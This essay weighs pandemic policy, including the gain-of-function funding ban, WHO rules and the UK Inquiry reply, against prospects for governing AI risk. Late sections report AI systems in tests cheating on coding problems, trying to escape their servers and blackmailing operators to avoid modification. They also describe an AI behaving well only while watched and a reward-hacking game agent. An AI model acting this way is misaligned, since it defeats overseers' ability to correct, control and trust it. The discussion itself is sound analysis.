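Scientists use gain-of-function methods for many harmless purposes, such as engineering viruses to attack cancer cells, but the dispute is about a few experiments that make dangerous pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease. Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research* describes the two experiments that started the dispute, both supported by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus until it passed between ferrets through the air. H5N1 had infected only about 600 people by early 2013, but its estimated fatality rate was more than 50%, though that estimate may be too high. Fouchier's version needed as few as five extra mutations, and he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

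Supporters of such work hope that health officials can watch wild viruses for the mutations found in a laboratory and prepare in time. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic, doubts that those mutations are the ones that would arise in nature.

Soares thought that stopping gain-of-function research should be far easier than restraining AI, so he took the failure to stop it as a bad sign. Governments fund much of the research and could end it by withdrawing the money, and he estimated that its only real supporters were about half a dozen researchers.

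Lipsitch's argument does not depend on the virus having escaped from a laboratory. He told Undark that, whatever its origin, COVID-19 showed that a global pandemic is "not a storybook or science fiction concern". Laboratory accidents are common enough to worry about, with one count finding more than 2,300 infections acquired in laboratories between 1979 and 2015. If a new pandemic cost the $22 trillion that the Independent Panel cited for COVID-19, an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting one would have an expected cost of $2.2 billion.

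Soares underestimated the opposition to restricting gain-of-function research. In 2023, more than 100 co-authors defended the research in the Journal of Virology and accused Congress of feeding an "anti-science, fear-based movement". Their careers and scientific freedom were at stake, but far less money than is at stake in AI.

The US government's inaction after COVID-19 looks worse because officials already knew how to stop this work and had done so after much smaller scares. In 2014, after a series of unrelated laboratory safety incidents, the government paused new funding for some of these experiments. It lifted the pause in 2017.

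### The replies

Some of Soares's critics disputed his account of the record. Congress had dropped $30 billion for pandemic preparedness from President Biden's main spending bill, which one participant in the discussion blamed on a lack of public pressure. Another did a quick search and found sums of about $0.5 billion and $2 billion that Congress had approved or was still considering. Even if it all passed, it would be about 8% of the original plan. This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters do not reward spending on prevention.

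Soares had said that people tried valiantly to improve pandemic policy. The British participant who had found policy easy to influence objected that nobody in the discussion had listed the campaigns or policy papers. Without such a list, it is hard to tell whether governments refused or hardly anyone asked them. Others thought Soares was judging too early, because campaigns for major reforms usually take a long time.

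Soares himself considered whether the advisers were too junior. People from the effective altruism movement had only recently begun working on pandemic policy, and some of them might hold senior posts in 20 years. He had some sympathy for this view but doubted that sane advisers have much effect.

The defender of Soares quoted earlier thought that critics had misunderstood the purpose of the example. Soares's point was that COVID-19 gave people worried about AI a chance to test whether they could make a government perform much better than usual, and that they might not get another test that close to AI. Soares was not claiming that governments never do anything right. Who brings about a change also matters, because a change that a government makes for its own reasons is little evidence of what outside advisers can achieve.

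One reader asked Soares whether restrictions on gain-of-function research within the next year would noticeably change his estimate of how much a warning shot would help. The restrictions took about two and a half years to arrive.

### The American ban

The Biden administration wrote a stricter oversight policy in 2024, and universities prepared to follow it. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed the order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which told officials to revise or replace the policy.

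Some of the order took effect quickly. In June 2025, NIH announced that it would immediately end support for projects that met the order's definition in "countries of concern", such as China, or in countries with inadequate oversight (NIH, 2025). NIH also suspended all other such projects until the new policy was in place, according to the University of Maine, which quotes the notice. The permanent rules took much longer. The next table compares the deadlines in the order and in the policy that followed with what had happened by early October 2026.

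| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| New policy on federally funded research | 2 September 2025 | Dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late |
| Strategy for research without federal money, with proposals for any laws it needs | 1 November 2025 | The July 2026 policy leaves further action to a working group |
| Independent body to review borderline projects | 18 October 2026 | Not yet due |
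| Guidance for universities and other institutions | 17 November 2026 | Not yet due |
| Review committees at those institutions | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work with a biological agent if the work could cause serious harm to society and seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of this research.

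Researchers must state in writing whether a proposal could fall under the ban. If it might, they and a committee at their institution first weigh its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding it, they then write a full assessment and a plan for preventing banned work. The independent body reviews both, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency. A scientist whose funded project unexpectedly turns into banned research must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognise and report such research can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

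The ban covers only federal money, which leaves a large gap. The government acknowledges in the policy that it needs a new law to stop all such research by American institutions. Until one passes, institutions that take federal life sciences money must report their privately funded work of this kind, while those that take none are strongly encouraged, but not required, to adopt similar checks.

Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes essays on risky virology for the campaign group Biosafety Now, calls the policy excellent. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, he reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Lipsitch, who had also wanted tighter rules, thinks the wording leaves so much open that the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns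 Hopkins University, believes the government means to frighten scientists away from all research on infectious disease.

The suspended projects give Gronvall's complaint some support. 虎嗅网 reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. In late 2024, an NIH spokesperson told Undark that the agency was funding no studies likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. The ban may so far have stopped a good deal of research, but very little of the kind that worried Soares. It will matter more if somebody proposes another experiment like Fouchier's.

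Soares had complained that governments funded harmful research while neglecting useful work such as vaccine infrastructure. The administration dealt with the funding of harmful research but worsened the neglect of useful work by cancelling mRNA contracts.

### The international rules

In May 2025 the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement, a treaty meant to improve cooperation before and during the next pandemic. They left out an annex that would settle how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and who gets the vaccines and drugs developed from them. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 of them have ratified it.

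The delay affects the issue on which national interests conflict most. Richer countries bought most of the first COVID-19 vaccines, so poorer countries have good reason to want a guaranteed share of future vaccines before they promise samples. The agreement also doesn't ban gain-of-function research, so it doesn't provide the global coordination that Soares asked for.

In 2024, WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations to create a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). This would have given the WHO's director-general the stronger signal he lacked in February 2020. The amendments did not add an alert below the PHEIC, which might have ended the emergency committee's split in January 2020. Governments are also not obliged to act when a pandemic emergency is declared.

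The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. A year later, the U.S. Government was encouraging every country to end dangerous gain-of-function research, regardless of who funded it. Other governments have little reason to follow. Ralph Baric, an American coronavirus researcher, worries that the work will move to countries with looser rules. A review cited by Undark found that about half of published gain-of-function studies had American-affiliated authors, so American rules alone cannot cover much of the field.

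### Britain's reply to the Inquiry

Britain's changes are to its own emergency system. In March 2026, four months after Hallett's report on decision-making, the UK Government (2026) replied that it "broadly agrees" with her 19 recommendations.

The UK government revised its crisis handbook, known as the Amber Book, in April 2025. COBR would still manage the start of an emergency, but for a long one the handbook now recommends a central taskforce and two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations. Officials have also drafted a plan for how ministers would make decisions in a pandemic, and tested parts of the system in a national exercise in autumn 2025. South Korea benefited in 2020 from an exercise held only weeks before the virus arrived, so the UK's exercise may be more useful than the new committees if the government keeps repeating it.

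A new pandemic strategy commits officials to reviewing the evidence on measures that reduce community spread and to preparing options in advance, which nobody had done for a lockdown in 2020.

The government was more guarded about publishing scientific advice. Hallett wanted officials to routinely publish technical advice and the minutes of expert groups as early as possible. Under the government's guidance, SAGE's papers are to be published "as and when appropriate", and ministers judge the risks of releasing them. In 2020 SAGE began publishing its advice only on 29 May, more than two months after the lockdown began. If it had published its estimate of a five-day doubling time in early March, scientists outside the group could have challenged it while correcting it still mattered.

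The government also declined to make assessments of the effect on children's rights a legal requirement. It feared that officials would treat them as a formality, and pointed out that the Inquiry had recognised how little time there is for such work in a crisis. But the lack of time is a good reason to assess school closures before the next emergency. Reform can be slow when there is no crisis. Hallett asked the government to bring into force a duty in the Equality Act 2010 that requires public bodies to consider social and economic inequality. Sixteen years after the Act was passed, ministers were still working towards starting the duty in England.

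### How far the changes count against Soares

When Soares wrote that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing", the American ban did not exist. Its arrival weakens his evidence, but it gives only modest support to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that any government able to coordinate on AI would also be able to restrict gain-of-function research. Then

P(success on AI, given a ban) = P(success on AI) / P(ban)

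Kokotajlo mentioned a 10% chance of sane government action on AI. Someone who started with that estimate and thought a ban was as likely as not should raise it to 20% after seeing one. Someone who thought a ban was easy and gave it an 80% chance should raise the estimate only to 12.5%. Soares considered the ban very easy compared with AI, so he can accept that it happened without changing his view much. A ban that covers one country's public money should change his view less than this calculation suggests. The same calculation shows why he put so much weight on failure, because permanent failure at the easy task would reduce the chance of success on AI to zero.

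Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* links the ban to Trump's belief that the virus escaped from a laboratory, which nobody has established. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, says that little changed in the United States after COVID-19 until a modest policy in 2024, and that it took a new team at NIH to go further. He notes that most of the seven banned outcomes had appeared in an expert report in 2004, two decades before anyone in power wanted to act on them.

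This somewhat supports the view that policy depends on who the senior advisers are. But these people gained influence because a new president took office, not because pandemic experts slowly rose through the ranks, and Wain-Hobson does not credit effective altruists with the change. So outsiders have still not passed the test that Soares's defender described, which was to make a government perform unusually well.

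The record best supports the critics who urged patience. The order came more than five years after the WHO's emergency declaration, and the policy came 14 months after the order. Neither is a law, so a later president could withdraw both, just as Trump replaced the 2024 policy.

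## How far the COVID-19 case carries over to AI

A five-year wait for rules on dangerous research could be reasonable or disastrous, depending on how the threat develops in the meantime. Any comparison of AI with the pandemic has to start with speed, but people who make the comparison also disagree about who would have to act, who profits from the danger, and whether the threat can resist attempts to control it.

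### The delay counted in doublings

Checking Shah's view that a two-month lag would do little harm requires a growth rate for AI. Many writers take it from METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a system completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the same release, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling time of about 110 days, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027.

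If infections double every three days, an unchecked epidemic doubles 20 times during a two-month delay and becomes about a million times larger. The next table applies delays from the pandemic to the time horizon.

| Delay | Example from the pandemic | Doublings of the time horizon | Growth at 131 days | Growth at 110 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Most governments' first strong measures | 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 1.5 |
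| 11 months | From the genome to the first vaccine dose | 2.5 to 3 | × 6 | × 8 |
| 5 years | The American order on gain-of-function research | 14 to 17 | × 16,000 | × 100,000 |

On these figures, Shah is right about a two-month lag. But governments needed only two months because they were in an emergency, and he doubts that AI will bring one. Twenty doublings of 131 days each take a little over seven years, and campaigners normally allow six to ten years for a significant law. A government that dealt with AI through ordinary legislation could therefore let as many doublings pass as the slow governments of 2020 did. A law that took only five years would come after 14 doublings, about as many as Britain had between the time infections first reached ten a day and its lockdown.

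The growth rate is itself uncertain. METR's older set of tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days for the same period. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend steeper. Over five years, the older rate implies growth of about 2,000-fold, an eighth of what the newer rate implies. METR also warns, in its tracker *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its limited capacity can cause it to measure a new model late or skip it. American officials had a similar problem in February 2020, when they had few tests and results came late.

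### Why a time horizon is not a count of infections

Infected people infect others, and a roughly fixed share of the infected die, so ten times as many infections lead to about ten times as many deaths three weeks later. By contrast, an AI system with a two-hour time horizon, meaning it can complete two-hour tasks, does not create more such systems simply by existing, and nobody knows whether it is twice as dangerous as one with a one-hour time horizon.

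*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that METR's time horizon depends on how test scores are converted into hours. The horizon is roughly 10 raised to a multiple of a system's total score on METR's tasks, so it grows exponentially if the score rises by the same amount every year. The Epoch Capabilities Index, another measure of AI progress, has risen in a nearly straight line. If the horizon measured ability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than all the progress before it.

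Fourteen doublings of the time horizon may not mean 14 doublings of danger. Dates are a better guide, because a system reaches a given level on the same day whichever scale people use. If AI becomes dangerous when the horizon is 16 times today's, then at 131 days per doubling the danger is about 17 months away. A response that takes two months would leave 15 months to spare, but a law that takes five years would arrive more than three and a half years late. If the danger begins at 1,000 times today's horizon, the same law would still be about 17 months late. Nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether time horizons can be used to find it.

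Early harm from AI may also be a poor guide to later harm. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the Moon. In March 2020 British ministers could watch intensive care beds filling, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, ministers may never have a comparable curve for AI.

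An epidemic, though, has a known ceiling, the size of the population. A single infection that doubled every three days without interruption would reach all 8 billion people in about 100 days. John Coogan, who presents the technology show TBPN, objects to the comparison for this reason in *AI Is Not Covid*, a reply to Shumer. He notes that infections follow a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then flattens, whereas the energy available for AI could grow at least ten-trillion-fold. He still expects people to experience AI as a series of S-shaped curves, with bottlenecks and time to adjust. But waiting for the epidemic to reach its ceiling would have been a terrible policy. In spring 2020 the curves flattened long before the virus ran out of people to infect, because people stayed at home and governments ordered closures.

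The AI trend might flatten soon. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, fits an S-shaped curve to METR's data and finds that the fastest growth is already over. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, mocks the assumption of continued exponential growth as the "trillion pound baby fallacy". He means that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will not keep doing so until college. At that rate, an eight-pound baby would pass a trillion pounds at age 12.

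Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that every exponential flattens, but argues that this doesn't help anyone predict when. Forecasters can predict the end of an epidemic from how fast the virus spreads, how soon people recover and how many can still catch it. They have no such model for AI. The essay's list of misjudged curves starts with a Wharton team that used METR's data to forecast a slowdown. The next model released did not fit that forecast.

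For a trend that nobody understands, the essay recommends Lindy's law, which assumes that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within the next x years is x / (t + x). Counting from 2019, the AI trend is seven years old, so the chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. If a law takes five years to pass, the trend has a 58% chance of still continuing by then. That figure assumes almost complete ignorance, and anyone who knows something about chips or research budgets should adjust it.

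### Fewer people to persuade

Controlling the virus meant changing nearly everyone's behaviour. Shumer says a few hundred researchers at a handful of companies are shaping the future of AI. If he is right, anyone warning about AI has far fewer people to convince.

In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022), Soares dismissed the hope that a warning shot would reform governments. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that his main hope had always been that a warning shot would change the big developers, some of which already worried about the risk. Shah agreed, and expected a warning shot to bring more work on alignment and make companies more willing to adopt safety techniques.

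Two other participants gave numerical estimates. Thomas Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10%. If one came, he gave an 80% chance that developers and others would shift resources to safety and slow down, and a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplied together, these give less than 6%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, estimated a 75% chance of at least one warning shot, a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, a 35% chance that they could get it carried out, and a 5% chance that it would then make the difference between disaster and success. His combined estimate was 0.66%.

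Larsen's figures give a 56% chance of success once a warning shot has happened, and Lifland's give less than 1%. The gap is partly because Lifland considered only futures that would otherwise end in disaster. He also relied on outsiders with a plan, whereas Larsen expected the developers' own researchers to change their minds. Both wrote quickly, and another participant offered to bet against Larsen's 80%.

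Having few developers helps only if nearly all of them are careful, because a careful developer cannot shut out a careless one's mistakes the way New Zealand could shut out the virus by closing its border. In the 2020 discussion of Krakovna's post, Raemon expected several companies to have similar technology two years before the crucial change. Some would be cautious, as New Zealand was, and others would lack the will to slow down. If five developers each had an independent 90% chance of being careful, there would be a 59% chance that all five were.

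### Preventing the danger instead of containing it

Shah also thinks AI is easier to deal with because people can avoid building a dangerous system, whereas they cannot stop new diseases from appearing. Krakovna answered that governments could reduce contact with wild animals and tighten laboratory safety. Shah agreed that this lowers the risk but said it cannot remove it. He thought the fair comparison was with prevention before 2020, and he wasn't sure that governments had done badly at it, given what they knew then. Decades of argument over gain-of-function research suggest that prevention gets no more priority than preparation, even when the main step needed to stop the danger is ending a grant.

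Shah also argued that AI would bring fewer new problems than the pandemic. He expects the effects of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, to change dramatically as systems become more powerful. The causes should stay much the same, so researchers can study them in weaker systems. Raemon found this extremely surprising for a technology without precedent. Shah explained that he was counting from about two years before the point of no return, when people would already have seen most of the causes. He conceded that governments had failed at familiar tasks in 2020, so the newness of the virus did not excuse them.

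Another commenter doubted that weaker systems would reveal every problem. An AI might learn to value humans and later discover that the world consists of atoms, leaving it unclear what its values applied to. Shah replied that people had made the same discovery, so the problem would either be harmless or appear in systems less general than humans.

They could not agree on what counts as having met a problem before. In one well-known case, an AI trained to play a boat-racing game learned to circle for turbo boosts instead of finishing the race. A lesson about that game alone would not help prevent the next failure. If the lesson is that AI systems sometimes do things people don't want, solving that problem would mean solving alignment. Shah did not know how to settle the matter. The pandemic suggests that the useful lessons are neither very specific nor very general. Screening travellers for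 illness had worked against SARS but missed people who had COVID-19 without symptoms, while South Korea's lesson from MERS, to get tests approved quickly, also worked against COVID-19.

### How seriously states might take it

Kulveit noted that COVID-19 did not threaten states, and that some gained power over their citizens during the pandemic. AI may threaten states, which could make them respond faster. A participant in the 2022 discussion similarly thought that the US government took AI more seriously than COVID-19 because it saw AI as a national security issue, especially in relation to China.

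Another participant questioned whether a stronger sense of threat would help. A government worried about China might accept the danger of uncontrolled AI to stay ahead. In March 2020 the virus threatened every country, and even then governments competed for masks. If governments fear one another's AI more than they fear AI itself, feeling more threatened could make them speed up development.

### Why AI may be harder

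Wei Dai, answering Kulveit, listed the advantages governments had against COVID-19. People found it relatively easy to picture how the virus harmed them and what might stop it. Governments had already dealt with similar diseases, including SARS. Some effective measures, such as giving everyone good masks and closing borders, cost much less than their equivalents for AI would, and the virus could not plan. Dai thought AI would bring every political division the pandemic did and several more, including disputes over whether AI systems are sentient and deserve rights, whose values they should have and who should control them. If the median government did badly with these advantages, he saw little reason to expect it to do better on AI without them.

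Kulveit disputed the claim that people understood the danger. He had found that people were only mildly confused about how an individual gets infected, but often highly confused about exponential growth. The students who guessed 15,000 infections instead of a million are evidence for his view. But doctors at least agreed on how the virus killed people, while AI researchers do not agree on how, or whether, a misaligned system would kill people.

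The most important difference is probably that COVID-19 involved no opponent. New variants evaded some of people's immunity, but by chance and selection. An AI system that could plan might behave well while anyone was watching, and a threat that conceals itself has no equivalent of the case counts and genome sequences that the COVID-19 response depended on. *If Anyone Builds It* goes further, arguing that a superintelligence would give no warning shots, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. Developers could then blame whoever misused that system, or say that it had been too stupid to spot the problem and that the solution was a smarter one.

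Profit also makes restraint harder. Almost nobody profited from gain-of-function research, Soares's test case. A commenter on his post recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had found things easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". Chemical weapons were not very effective in modern war, and manufacturers could easily replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, since many states had reason to want them but few built them. However, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop their spread and protected many of those states. By contrast, the countries that could enforce a ban on AI are competing to build it, and the research is highly profitable.

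Unlike an epidemic, AI also has many benefits. *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing* (Chilson and Frazier, 2026) mentions a Cambridge project that helps stroke survivors speak again. A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the threat exceeds C/L, where C is what we give up by taking it and L is the loss it would prevent. C would be much larger for halting AI than for ordering masks, because it includes whatever good the halted systems would have done. L may be enormous too, so halting AI could still be worthwhile. But companies and patients would notice C immediately, while nobody would see L if the precaution worked.

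### Whether the pandemic resembles a slow takeoff at all

Matthew Barnett objected to Krakovna's comparison in 2020 because he thought a pandemic has more in common with a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, but in a slow takeoff, AI systems all over the world would improve gradually and do much of the economy's work before anything drastic happened, so people would notice them as they notice cars. He thought COVID-19 was easier to dismiss because most people could not see it around them, it took months of data to show that it was worse than flu, and its victims were mostly old.

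Another participant replied that swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had already served as warnings, and that Bill Gates had publicly warned of a pandemic. Krakovna agreed, and thought the world's readiness before 2020 was the part of the pandemic most relevant to a slow takeoff. She accepted that epidemics do not become steadily more severe and that AI would probably improve more gradually, which gave her some optimism. But she doubted that people who saw AI's economic effects would infer that much more powerful systems were coming. She thought that if every home had a robot, some owners would take the risks more seriously, while others would point out that their robot was not trying to take over the world.

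The reaction to Shumer's essay in 2026 fits her prediction better than Barnett's. Several of Shumer's critics agreed that AI coding tools had improved remarkably but did not accept his conclusions about what would come next.

Gradual change in AI could also remove the sudden shock that finally made governments act on COVID-19. Most of that shock came in about two weeks of March, when Italian hospitals filled up. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists suddenness among the properties of a useful warning shot, because people get used to harm that accumulates slowly, which it calls "frog boiling". A slow takeoff gives institutions more time to respond but may never produce a similar shock.

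### The comparison returns in 2025 and 2026

Julian Schrittwieser revived the comparison on 27 September 2025 in an essay called "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He is a researcher at Anthropic, an AI company that benefits if people expect rapid progress. He likened talk of an AI bubble to early 2020, when public figures "kept treating it as a remote possibility or a localized phenomenon" although the trend was obvious (quoted in PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*). Krakovna had blamed institutions that did not act on the warnings, while Schrittwieser blamed commentators who would not extrapolate.

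*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* uses the same reasoning. Effective altruists were right about the virus because they followed its growth rate when news reports described 300 cases outside China as too few to justify alarm. The essay says AI task lengths double twice a year, and anything that does so grows a millionfold in a decade. The arithmetic is correct, but the essay's example is an epidemic that kept growing, while Ebola's growth stopped.

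Shumer's February 2026 essay had nearly 50 million views by the time Marcus replied, far more than Schrittwieser's subject usually attracts. Shumer described telling an AI system to build an app, leaving for four hours and returning to finished work. He expected people in law, finance and medicine to have the same experience within one to five years, or sooner. Anyone could check the case counts Falkovich cited in February 2020, but Shumer mostly asked readers to trust his own account.

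Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objected that Shumer gave no data on how often the finished apps contained errors. Shumer had cited METR's measurements without mentioning that they cover coding tasks and count a task as within a system's reach at a 50% success rate. Marcus also cited another METR study, in which programmers sometimes believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. He conceded that something had recently changed and that people could now leave the newest systems to work alone for longer. His objections weaken the claim about reliability more than the claim about growth, because capability measured at a fixed success rate can still grow.

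Coogan also objected that COVID-19 could infect anyone, so it made sense to warn everyone, whereas AI that mainly writes software would affect people unevenly. Patients still want a human surgeon, and parents will not let a robot look after their children. This is a good reply to Shumer, who was writing about jobs, but it does not answer Krakovna's argument, because the risks she had in mind would affect surgeons too.

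In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pedro Pavón contrasts the virus, which he calls "fast, biological, and indifferent to human institutions", with AI, which reaches people through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. He is right that a hospital will take months to approve a new system. But institutions also affected the spread of the virus, since England's lockdown cut transmission by about three-quarters. And although procurement rules slow the companies that buy AI, developers can keep improving it.

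Chilson and Frazier, who both work with the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours new technology, thought the comparison was harmful. They argued that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions was bound to frighten people, and that fear makes people miss opportunities and pushes legislators to restrict AI. They also thought the panic of 2020 had been excessive even for a pandemic. Krakovna had predicted that people who urge early action on AI would seem to be panicking, and Chilson and Frazier describe Shumer in almost those terms, though that does not make their criticism wrong. Shumer later said that he had not meant to scare anyone.

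### Reactions to AI's own warnings

According to Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, by August 2025 AI systems had, in tests, cheated on coding problems, tried to escape the servers they ran on and tried to blackmail their operators to avoid modification. Yudkowsky and Soares write that around 2010 some people had expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape, but that the actual response was "a collective shrug".

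The supplement suggests why people might shrug off AI misbehavior. The systems misbehaved only some of the time, in contrived tests, and may have been playing a role. Developers also have an incentive to play down such results, even to themselves, and the next attempt would then seem like old news. People who called the coronavirus "just like the flu" had fewer facts to explain away and no product to sell. But contrived tests are weaker evidence than deaths in Wuhan, so a reader could reasonably give them less weight. Early indifference can also give way to action. Most governments were still shrugging in February 2020 but acted in March.

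The supplement makes a stronger point, which is that AI developers correct failures without finding out exactly what went wrong. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaking coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen, and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI system misbehaves, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare. Shah's hope that people will learn from weaker systems depends on their being able to find the cause of a problem and design a fix for it, as NASA did. Virologists could do this in 2020 because they had a genome within weeks of the first cases and already knew which protein to target.

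Other reactions were faster than in 2020. According to Shumer, investors wiped $1 trillion off the value of software companies in one week of February 2026. In February 2020, share prices had reached a record while cases multiplied. But the investors in 2026 were reacting to competition from AI, not to the danger that worries Krakovna. Politicians were moving in more than one direction. Chilson and Frazier complained that legislators were under pressure to clamp down on AI. They also praised Montana for passing a law that limits restrictions on residents' use of AI, and said other states were considering similar bills. That looks more like the politicised response Dai expected than like indifference.

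A shock can also produce a strong response aimed at the wrong target. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them. Some officials already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, if people in several governments had prepared beforehand. Taiwan had similarly prepared for an epidemic, and its command centre had existed for 16 years when the virus arrived.
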